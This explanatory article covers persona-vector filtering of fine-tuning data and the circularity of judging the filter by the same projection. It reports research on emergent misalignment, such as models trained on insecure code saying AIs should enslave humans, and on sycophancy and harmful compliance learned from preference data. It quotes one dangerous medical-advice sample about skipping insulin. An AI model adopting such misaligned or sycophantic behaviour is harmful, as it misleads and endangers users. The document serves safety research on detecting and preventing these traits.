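# Filtering fine-tuning data by a trait direction, and how to show that the filter worked

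## How a trait direction is used to filter fine-tuning data

Filtering fine-tuning data by a trait direction is a method for keeping a language model from acquiring an unwanted character trait while it learns something else. Training an existing model further on new examples can, for example, make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or flatters them at the cost of accuracy. To prevent this, developers can score every training example for the trait using the model's internal activations, remove the highest-scoring examples, and train on the rest. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the underlying technique in July 2025 under the name "persona vectors", and several groups have since restated it, varied it, and applied it to other traits and models.

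### Why fine-tuning can add a trait

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, more specific dataset, updating its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with one response, and training makes that response more probable after that prompt. The other common form uses preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, the better one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used algorithm for this, and developers often run it after supervised fine-tuning.

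Either kind of training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every response was code with a security hole and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were malicious, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data is called emergent misalignment. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as uneven across test questions.

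Two of the control runs did not produce similar behaviour. One trained the model on secure code in the same format. The other used the same insecure code, but the user in the prompt had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model picks up the assistant's apparent intent, and not just the content of its messages. A filter therefore has to score a response together with its prompt.

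Data can cause misalignment without looking harmful. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and trained on the numbers alone, which again produced misaligned answers. Those sequences were full of numbers such as 666 and 911. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a related experiment in which researchers took sequences from a misaligned model and removed every one that contained a number with a known bad association. Training on the rest could still cause misalignment.

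Researchers designed all of this synthetic data to produce unwanted traits. Ordinary pipelines also produce them, unintentionally. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A pool of 20 models had supplied the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them. In some pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. After DPO, the model complied about 7% of the time when a harmful request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused the same requests without one.

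Filtering is harder in the case of the successor model, OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often it gives up a correct answer to a factual question when the user pushes back. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO, yet they found no overt instance of such agreement in the preference data. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model had written the accepted response and a small model the rejected one. The large model gave way to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 learned this difference from the pairs. Because each pair looked neutral by itself, a method that scores examples one at a time has little to detect, and removing the top-ranked examples had little effect.

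### Extracting the direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the model holds a vector for every token, a list of typically several thousand numbers called the token's activation. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector from the layer below. These running sums are called the "residual stream" (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*). A vector can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The method assumes that some character traits correspond, at least roughly, to straight lines through that space, so that a response further along the line shows more of the trait.

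To find the trait direction, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, then compare the model's activations on the two sets. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers. They started with a one-sentence description of altruistic responses and had another model write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They then put ten prefixes in front of each dilemma, five calling for an altruistic answer and five for the opposite, which made 500 combinations.

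A model instructed to show a trait does not always do so, so an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts against a written rubric, rates every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the response meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. Keeping responses that ignore the instruction would make the two groups more alike. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the check necessary for a meaningful direction, and they also have the judge rate coherence, since a garbled response carries little information about character. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a threshold of 50 for both trait and coherence, following Chen and colleagues.

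The researchers then run the surviving responses through the model again and record the activation of every token at every layer. They average over only the response tokens. The average at one chosen layer is written a(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The prompt still affects a(x, y), because each token's activation depends on the text before it. The same insecure code can therefore have a different a(x, y) after an innocent request than after a request for a teaching example.

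The last step is a subtraction. If p₁ … pₘ are the averaged activations of the responses with the trait, and q₁ … qₙ those of the responses without it, then

d = (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ qⱼ

v = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The vector v, which has length 1, is the trait direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the difference of means in this general form, with two sets that may differ in size. Sun and Zhang average over matched pairs, which comes to the same thing when m = n and has an advantage: both groups then contain answers to the same questions, so that the subject matter largely cancels and the trait remains. With two invented dimensions in place of thousands, suppose that the trait responses average (5, 6) and the others (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8).

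Each layer yields its own direction, so researchers have to choose a layer. Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28, while *Persona Matters* uses the layer about halfway up. Researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the trait appears. In the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of $100 to give away, Qwen 2.5-7B gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker and more erratic effects, so a low value along v does not necessarily indicate the opposite trait. Without a test like this, researchers know only that v separates two sets of text, and it may not affect the model's behavior.

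Filtering requires the direction to exist before fine-tuning starts, and there is decent evidence that it often does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for traits including evil and sycophancy from checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo 3, and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates persona structure in a released instruction-tuned model before any harmful fine-tuning.

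For some traits, however, the standard procedure produces no usable direction. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refuses to write examples when its instructions contain the word "evil", so there are no trait responses to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model and applied it to the original. They labelled five further traits of the same model "intractable", meaning that either extraction failed or the direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The procedure also failed on the first OLMo 3 checkpoints, whose output was incoherent or did not express the trait on request. It therefore works best on models that can and will express the unwanted trait coherently, and safety training may make models unwilling to express the traits that developers most want to filter out.

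### Scoring a training example

Given v, the projection of a text is the dot product of its activation with v: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The result is a single number that states how far the activation lies along the trait direction. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out two ways to turn it into a score for a training example with prompt x and response y. The vector filter uses the projection of the training response alone:

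vector filter = v · a(x, y)

The projection difference also needs y′, the response that the untrained model (the model as it stands before this fine-tuning) would itself give to x:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

This illustration uses v = (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for sycophancy and two invented examples. In the poem example, a user shows a poem and the training response is full of praise, but the untrained model would have praised it almost as warmly. In the false-claim example, a user states something untrue and the training response mildly agrees, whereas the untrained model would have corrected the user. The assumed activations are as follows.

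| Training example | a(x, y) | a(x, y′) | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| False claim | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The vector filter gives the poem a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. For the false claim, the difference between the two activations is (2, 1), so the projection difference is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The vector filter would therefore remove the poem first, while the projection difference would remove the false claim first.

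The disagreement comes from y′, the model's own response. Fine-tuning can change the model through the gap between the response in the data and what the model would usually write, so training on a response it would have given anyway has very little effect, however sycophantic that response is. Kowal and colleagues criticize the vector filter on these grounds, because it can assign high scores to examples that resemble what the model already writes. They also derive the projection difference, under strong simplifications, as an approximation to an example's influence during training. The distinction should matter most for traits that the model already has to some degree, and least where its own answers show the trait at about the same low level on every prompt, because subtracting a near-constant leaves the ranking about the same.

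Generating y′ takes time because the model has to write an answer to every prompt in the dataset. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues report 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 seconds with the projection difference. Influence functions, an older method that uses gradients to estimate how each example shifts the model's weights, took 1,161 seconds. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking all 378,341 OLMo 2 pairs costs about $30 with activations and $500 with an LLM judge that reads every pair.

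For preference data, Xiao and Aranguri use the rejected response in place of y′ and subtract its activation from that of the accepted response. They also depart from the standard method in how they score responses and build the direction. They divide the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine similarity, so long activations get no extra score and the ranking can change. They built the direction from a model that had already learned the bad behaviour, by contrasting its responses with its predecessor's on 150 prompts that brought out that behaviour. This requires a full training run before filtering, but nobody has to name the trait in advance.

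To draw a direction from a written description, someone must first name the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) screened training texts with eight such directions and acknowledges that this could not flag a corpus with a fault outside those eight. It compared two ways of writing texts that teach a model a false claim, and only the projection on sycophancy separated the two versions for all seven claims. But the texts with the higher projection came from a prompt that told the writing model to assert the claim and never qualify it. The paper concedes that the projection may have reflected this compliant manner and been unrelated to the misalignment that training on the texts causes. A high score describes how the untrained model represents a text, and only a training run can show what training on that text will do.

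### From scores to a retrained model

Kowal and colleagues tested the whole procedure on four datasets in which they knew which examples were bad. Half of each dataset was sound, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or faulty arithmetic. In one medical example, the assistant suggests to a patient with diabetes that skipping every third dose of insulin could help. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on these mixtures and focused on two traits, evil and sycophancy.

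The developers run every example through the model before fine-tuning and compute its vector filter or projection difference. They rank the examples by this score and choose a cutoff. Examples above the cutoff are flagged, and those below it are the kept data. The scores alone don't determine how much to remove, because they vary continuously, and Kowal and colleagues found that even among the bad examples, some were much worse than others. They tried a range of fractions. Xiao and Aranguri flagged 30,000 pairs, about 8% of their dataset, for their main comparison. The developers then train the original model on the kept data. They must start from the original model because further training of one that has already seen the flagged examples would test whether the trait can be undone, not whether filtering prevented it.

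The final step is to measure the new model. Developers can run a behavioural test, which measures what the model says or does. Xiao and Aranguri gave the retrained model 120 harmful requests with harmless formatting instructions, sampled 100 responses to each and had an LLM judge count how many complied. Developers can also compute the projection of the new model's activations on v and check whether it has fallen. This takes little compute, and projections do carry information about trained models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked the change along an "evil" direction over 20 prompts during training. A detector using only this change missed 3.7% of the misaligned cases and raised a false alarm on 25.5% of the others. After filtering, however, the developers have chosen the training data by its projection on the same direction. This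 raises the question of whether a fall in the new model's projection is evidence that filtering prevented the trait, or whether only the behavioural test counts.

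## Why a lower projection after filtering is partly guaranteed

Suppose that developers filter a dataset by a trait direction v, retrain the model on the kept data, and find that its answers have a lower projection on v than the answers of a model trained on the full dataset. They might report that filtering reduced the trait. That report combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- The kept data has a lower mean projection than the full dataset. This is true by arithmetic.
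- The retrained model's answers have a lower projection than they would have had without the filter. A first-order calculation predicts this, but it is not certain.
- The retrained model shows less of the trait. This is an open empirical question.

### The kept data

A filter that removes a fraction f of the examples lowers the mean score of the dataset by

f × (mean score of the flagged examples − mean score of the kept data)

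The filter removes the highest-scoring examples, so the mean score has to fall unless all the scores are equal. If it removes 8% of the examples, and those score 3 points higher on average than the rest, the mean falls by 0.08 × 3 = 0.24.

Removing the examples that lie furthest along a direction v lowers the mean projection onto v for any v, even one drawn at random. A lower mean in the kept data therefore gives no information about the trait.

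### How the filter acts on the model

The link from the data to the model is less direct. Training on an example changes the weights, and the new weights produce different activations on later inputs. Kowal and colleagues worked through the algebra of this link to explain why projection scores, which take little compute, can be used in place of influence functions. The same algebra predicts the projection that developers measure after retraining.

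Take one training example and one test input. The loss L is a number that shrinks as the model gives the training response a higher probability. The gradient ∇_θ L lists how fast L changes with each of the weights θ. A training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, scaled by the learning rate η:

Δθ = −η ∇_θ L

Let P = v · a be the projection of the test input's activation. For a small step, P changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with Δθ:

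ΔP ≈ −η (∇_θ P)ᵀ ∇_θ L

Both gradients pass through the activations at the chosen layer. For each input, the Jacobian J is a table of how fast each entry of the activation changes with each weight. By the chain rule, ∇_θ P = J_testᵀ v and ∇_θ L = J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL, where ∇ₐL lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of the training example's activation. Substituting these gives

ΔP ≈ −η vᵀ M ∇ₐL, with M = J_test J_trainᵀ

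The matrix M describes how a change in the activation on the training input carries over to the activation on the test input. Both inputs pass through the same weights, so adjusting the weights to move one activation also moves the other.

Kowal and colleagues then make two simplifications. They set M to the identity matrix, which means that the change carries over exactly as it is. They also assume that the activation needs to move from the model's own answer y′ towards the training response y. In symbols, for some positive constant c,

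−∇ₐL ≈ c [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

and therefore

ΔP ≈ ηc × projection difference

The gradient ∇ₐL points towards higher loss and training moves the other way, so the influence formula needs a minus sign for a response with more of the trait to raise the projection. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their first formula but drop it from the later ones, so their last step, read literally, has the right sign only if the constant of proportionality is negative. Their ranking is still sensible, since a high projection difference predicts a rise along v.

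In the invented example from the previous section, the false claim had a projection difference of 2.0 and the poem 0.3. One step on the false claim should therefore raise the projection nearly seven times as much as one step on the poem. Over T small steps on randomly drawn examples, the predicted change is Tηc times the mean projection difference of the training data. Removing the examples with the largest projection differences necessarily lowers that mean, and so lowers the predicted change. On this calculation, those are also the examples that would most raise the projection the developers later report.

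### Where the prediction can fail

The calculation describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and the Jacobians change along the way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives some evidence on how long a first-step prediction lasts. It measured a log-probability margin, which is how much more probable misaligned answers are than aligned ones under the model. The predicted effect of the first step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in this margin, out to 375 steps. First-order predictions can therefore hold up fairly well for a quantity inside the model. However, most of this correlation arose because the margin moved more easily on some prompts than on others, whichever dataset the model trained on, and the datasets did not differ in judged behaviour in the expected way.

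Considering only one step also leaves out how examples interact. If two examples teach the same thing, removing one may change very little. Influence functions account for some of this with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Kowal and colleagues replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, a common shortcut that they say has had mixed results. They also acknowledge that projection scores don't account for the effect of removing an example. In their comparison, the projection scores correlated more strongly with each other than with ordinary influence functions.

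Setting M to the identity is a bigger assumption. It removes the test input from the formula, so an example has the same predicted effect on a medical question as on a poem. With the true M, the actual effect can even be the opposite of the predicted one. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the training response differs from the model's own answer by (1, 2), which is a projection difference of 1. If the rows of M are (2, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2), the step moves the test activation in the direction (−1, 2.5), which lowers the projection even though the predicted change was a rise.

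Kowal and colleagues found that projection methods did well when the bad training data resembled the evaluation questions, as with medical advice and opinions. They did much worse on wrong answers to grade-school arithmetic problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This would be expected if M is far from the identity for very different inputs. But the experiment measured behaviour, so the failure could also come from the step from projection to behaviour.

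The assumption about the gradient is also approximate, and Kowal and colleagues argue for it in words without deriving it. A gradient describes a small adjustment at each token of the training response, while a(x, y) − a(x, y′) compares averages over two complete texts, which may differ in length and content. The vector filter is a further approximation because it leaves out y′. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model's answers were already somewhat sycophantic before training.

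The training method also affects how the projection changes. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code moved a model's representations towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it whether the code was insecure or secure. A calculation based only on the data and v cannot predict this difference.

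The derivation assumes a fixed test text, but developers usually measure the projection on answers that the retrained model writes. The projection can then change because the new weights process text differently or because the model writes different text. Layers above the chosen one affect what the model writes, but not the chosen layer's activations for a fixed text. Developers can separate the two causes by also running the new answers through the original model.

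For these reasons, the projection might not fall, but a fall is still expected when the data is close to the test prompts and the filter removes the most extreme examples.

### When the trait has another route

Even a large fall in the projection may correspond to a modest change in behaviour. Consider an invented dataset of 1,000 examples. Fifty of them push the model one unit along the measured direction v. Another fifty push it one unit along a direction that nobody has measured. The other 900 push it along neither. The model's position along each direction is the mean over the examples that it trains on, and its behaviour depends on both:

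behaviour = 0.6 × measured + 0.8 × unmeasured

| Training data | Measured | Unmeasured | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 examples | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Without the 50 that push along v | 0 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| Without the 50 that push along the unmeasured direction | 0.053 | 0 | 0.032 |

A perfect filter for v removes the first fifty examples and cuts the projection by 100%, but behaviour falls by only about 40%, from 0.070 to 0.042. The position along the unmeasured direction rises slightly, from 50/1,000 to 50/950, because the fifty examples that contribute to it now make up a larger share of the data.

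The last row shows what would have happened if the developers had removed the other fifty examples. Behaviour would have fallen by about 55%, but the projection on v would have risen by about 5%. Anyone who chose between the two filters by projection would therefore pick the one that reduces the behaviour less.

Developers also can't infer the weights in the formula from the projection. The first filter would remove the trait completely if behaviour depended entirely on v, but would make the trait slightly stronger if behaviour depended entirely on the unmeasured direction. The projection falls by 100% in both cases, so developers need to measure behaviour to tell which case applies.

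The OLMo 3 preference data may be a real example of this, since removing the top-ranked pairs had little effect. In such a dataset, a filter can lower the score it ranks by while leaving in most of what causes the trait.

### When the direction itself contains error

So far we have assumed that v accurately measures one part of the trait. In practice, researchers estimate v from a limited set of responses, and the estimate includes incidental differences between the two groups. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of responses and warns that it may also encode differences in content or style. The paper therefore uses the direction to trace computations inside the model, not as a direct measure of misalignment.

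Careful extraction reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* ran the model on each response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The response text was identical both times, so it could not cause the difference in activations. The resulting set of directions still overlapped with a separately extracted set for writing style, with a score of 0.182 compared with about 0.0016 expected for random sets.

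Such an error affects the filter and the outcome in the same way. Write the estimated direction as

v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) e

where u is the direction that the trait really follows, e is the error, at right angles to u, and both have length 1. The number ρ is the cosine similarity between v and u. The filter then removes examples partly because they are high in e. If the developers measure the outcome with the same v, a fall along e counts towards their result just as much as a fall along u.

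The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that the examples' positions along u and e are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. Removing the top 10% by score lowers the mean projection on v by 0.195 standard deviations, whatever ρ is. The mean along u falls by ρ times as much:

| Cosine similarity of v and u | Fall along v | Fall along u |
|---|---|---|
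| 1 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 0.6 | 0.195 | 0.117 |
| 0 | 0.195 | 0 |

With ρ = 0.6, only 36% (ρ²) of the reported fall in projection comes from the trait, and the other 64% comes from removing error. With ρ = 0, the filter has selected on pure noise, yet the kept data's projection falls as much as it would with a perfect direction. The retrained model's projection has the same problem to the extent that the first-order prediction holds.

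Neuroscientists call a closely related mistake "double dipping". Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define it as using the same dataset to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, where the result is not independent of the selection. They demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They first used all the scans to select voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain image, whose activity differed between conditions. They then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier using the selected voxels appeared to identify both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but random numbers put through the same analysis gave equivalent results.

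With properly selected voxels, accuracy dropped to chance (50%) for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the kind of object dropped to about 75% but remained significant. So only the object finding was real, although the two original findings had looked equally convincing.

A second demonstration is closer to the case of a direction that is mostly right. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D, and they located it by comparing A with D. The comparison found the region correctly but also included some voxels at the edge whose noise happened to favour A. These voxels biased the measurement even though the region was real. The region appeared to respond more to A than to B, and this false difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations.

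Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found double dipping in 42% of them. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because some claims did not depend on the biased result and some distortions may have been small.

The usual remedy is to select with one set of data and test with another. After filtering, the retrained model's answers are already new data, and the test prompts may well be new too. But developers reuse v to measure those answers, so the error in v carries over. A second direction, estimated from fresh prompts and responses, would not share the random part of that error, but it could still share a systematic part. If the same judge picks long-winded responses as examples of sycophancy both times, both directions will partly measure length.

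### The argument from steering

Researchers often defend a direction by showing that steering along it produces the trait. If steering along v makes a model sycophantic, v is a cause of sycophancy and not just a correlate, which rules out the worst case above, where v has nothing to do with the trait. But it follows that a model lower on v is less sycophantic only if v is the only way to produce sycophancy, and steering doesn't show that. Steering along v would have worked in the 1,000-example dataset too.

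Steering also doesn't determine which direction to measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. When the steering strength α is small, adding αv to the activations, where v is the steering vector, changes the model's output by about αGv. The matrix G lists how fast each output score changes with each entry of the activation. If another vector w has no effect on the output (Gw = 0), then v + w steers the model just as v does. Language models have many such vectors w, so many different directions pass the same steering test.

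Filters based on these directions can remove different training examples. Suppose that v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), and that two examples have activations (1, 0) and (0.2, 3). Their projections on v are 1 and 0.2, so a filter based on v removes the first example first. When v + w is scaled to length 1, their projections on it are 0.71 and 2.26, so a filter based on v + w removes the second example first. The developers could not use a steering test to choose between these filters.

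Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on two small models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They compared the standard difference of means with a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet the two directions produced outputs that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on automatic trait classifiers. This experiment is less convincing than the algebra, because two interventions that both have little effect will also produce similar outputs.

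*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether adding a small set of directions, rather than a single v, causes misalignment and whether removing them eliminates it. Adding them to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from a misaligned model's activations as it wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have arisen through other mechanisms, or the removal may have been too weak. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

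The same paper also contains the best evidence on the other side. When the researcher removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. In this model, misalignment seems to have needed these directions to form. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have made it unable to represent a bad character at all. Blocking a direction during training is also much stronger than filtering, because it prevents every example from using that direction, whereas after filtering the kept examples can still push the model along v or any other direction.

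Pushing a model down along a trait direction can also fail to reduce the trait. The paper cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the increase is uncertain. They suggest that the optimizer compensated for the push.

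### What a lower projection does show

A lower projection after filtering shows that the filter did what it was built to do. The scores identified examples that affect the projection, and training without them lowered it. This is a useful check, since the calculation behind the scores could have failed in several ways, but it is a mistake to describe the result as a reduction in the trait.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They compare the test with a reference standard, the best available way of deciding who has the disease. If the test's results help determine the reference standard, the two will tend to agree, and the test will look more accurate than it is. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) call this incorporation bias in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. They describe a study of whether X-rays and CT scans can detect a faulty shunt,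 a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at those images before deciding.

Sometimes a test and the reference used to check it overlap completely. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticizes three studies of how well police evaluators recognize drug impairment, because the same field sobriety test served as both the test being evaluated and the reference. Filtering by v and then measuring success by v has nearly the same problem. The main filtering studies, by Kowal and colleagues and by Xiao and Aranguri, avoid it by judging the retrained model on what it writes.

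Using the same measurement twice is acceptable if the claim is narrow enough. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses software that looks for inflammation around the root of a tooth. If the software's stated task is to find a dark area on an X-ray, an expert's reading of the same X-ray is an adequate standard. Researchers go wrong when they describe agreement with that reading as detection of the disease. Likewise, developers can use v to support a claim about the projection on v, but they need evidence that doesn't come from v to support a claim about sycophancy.

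A lower projection is weak evidence that filtering prevented the trait, because the projection is likely to fall either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it falls in 95% of cases where filtering works and in 90% of cases where it does not. Developers who start out thinking that success and failure are equally likely should raise their estimate of success from 50% to about 51% if the projection falls, and lower it to about 33% if it does not. A projection that does not fall is therefore more informative, and is a reason to check the scoring code, the choice of layer, and whether the kept data still pushes the model along v.

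## Choosing the comparison runs

If a model trained on the kept data gives sycophantic answers to 5% of the questions in a behavioural test, the filter may not have prevented anything. The model might have scored 5% without any filter, or if developers had removed the same number of examples at random. To rule out such explanations, developers train more models with the same settings on different selections of the data, and give every model the same test.

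| Run | Training data | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | The model already had the trait |
| Full-data run | Every example | Training on this data never adds the trait |
| Random-removal run | The dataset minus as many examples as the filter removed, chosen at random | Any smaller dataset would have given the same result |
| Other-direction run | The dataset after filtering by a random or unrelated direction | Any ranking by projection would have worked |
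| Flagged-only run | Only the flagged examples | The flagged examples cannot produce the trait |
| True-label run | The dataset minus examples known to be bad | Removing examples cannot work, however accurate the filter |
| LLM-judge run | The dataset minus the examples that an LLM judge ranks highest | Reading the text would have worked just as well |

Any claim that filtering worked requires comparisons with the untrained model, the full-data run and the random-removal run. The other runs support narrower claims, such as the claim that the filter works because v represents the trait. Developers may not be able to do all of these runs. Xiao and Aranguri studied one behaviour in depth because every change to the data required a complete DPO run on OLMo 2.

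### The untrained model and the full-data run

The difference between the full-data run and the untrained model is the amount of the trait that training added. The share that the filter prevented is therefore

share prevented = (full data − filtered) / (full data − untrained)

Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers 20% of the time after fine-tuning on all the data and 5% of the time after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The filter prevented the whole increase if the model already gave such answers 5% of the time before fine-tuning, but 75% of the increase if it never gave them.

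Sometimes training on the unfiltered data doesn't increase the trait, so no filter can show a benefit. Kowal and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not make Llama-3.1-8B misaligned at all. Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 1 out of 100 for evil after training on the same dataset.

Fine-tuning itself can also cause a small increase, whatever the data contains. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) allowed for this when they benchmarked 17 models on 16 kinds of misbehaviour. They fine-tuned models on harmless questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and geography, and measured how far each model's behaviour drifted. They counted a model as having acquired a misbehaviour only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than this drift. By that standard, misbehaviour emerged in only about 22% of the cases in their test set. Without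 a harmless run for comparison, developers may mistake this drift for an effect of the flagged examples.

### The random-removal run

Filtering makes the dataset smaller. A model that trains on fewer examples may learn less of everything in them, including the trait, so some of the improvement after filtering may come from the smaller dataset, regardless of which examples the developers removed.

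The size of this effect varies. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to 44 unrelated questions were then misaligned, and removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Xiao and Aranguri also saw little effect. Their model complied with 7.63% of harmful requests after training on all the pairs, and with 6.67% to 8.18% after random removals of different sizes. But randomly removing half of a dataset can lower misalignment by a quarter, as in the risky-finance test described at the end of this section.

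Part of the effect may come from training for fewer steps, since one pass through a smaller dataset is shorter. Developers can hold the number of steps constant by repeating some of the kept examples. Paulo and colleagues tried this and got almost the same results. But repetition can also affect the model, so the random-removal run should handle it the same way as the filtered run.

The random-removal run also helps in judging side effects. The model refused 6.8% of a set of harmless requests when trained on all the data, 9.2% after Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs with their trait direction, and 8.8% after they removed the same number at random. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on which pairs they removed, and all of it may be noise. The model's score on grade-school maths problems hardly changed (72.5% with all the data and 72.9% after filtering), so the filter did not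 lower compliance simply by making the model learn less.

An ordinary random sample matches the flagged examples only in number. The flagged examples may be longer than average, or come mostly from one topic or source. If v partly measures length, the filter removes long responses, and removing any long responses might have the same effect. Developers can test this by drawing a random sample with the same mix of lengths and topics as the flagged examples.

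Comparison runs should also remove data in the same units as the filter. In another experiment, Xiao and Aranguri identified the four source models whose responses were most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs, and removed every pair in which one of those models had supplied the accepted response. Compliance fell to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on the ranking method. A matching comparison run would remove the pairs whose accepted responses came from four other source models, chosen so that about as many pairs are removed.

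Researchers often train another model without the lowest-scoring examples. This model should show more of the trait if the ranking is informative. Removing equal numbers of the highest and lowest scorers controls for dataset size, but the gap between the two models can exaggerate the benefit of filtering. Paulo and colleagues ranked the career examples by influence functions, using EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian efficiently. Misalignment was about 40% without the most influential fifth and almost 55% without the least influential fifth, a gap of about 15 points. Random removal and the full dataset both gave about 45%, so filtering out the most influential examples reduced misalignment by only about 5 points.

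The same experiment with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, shows the problem more clearly. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect, while removing those it rated least harmful raised misalignment to about 47%. The two runs differed even though the filter had no clear benefit.

### Random and unrelated directions

Random removal takes examples from all parts of the dataset. A filter based on any direction, even a meaningless one, removes the examples whose activations lie furthest along that direction. Those examples may share a feature, such as their format or subject, so removing them may change the model in ways that random removal does not.

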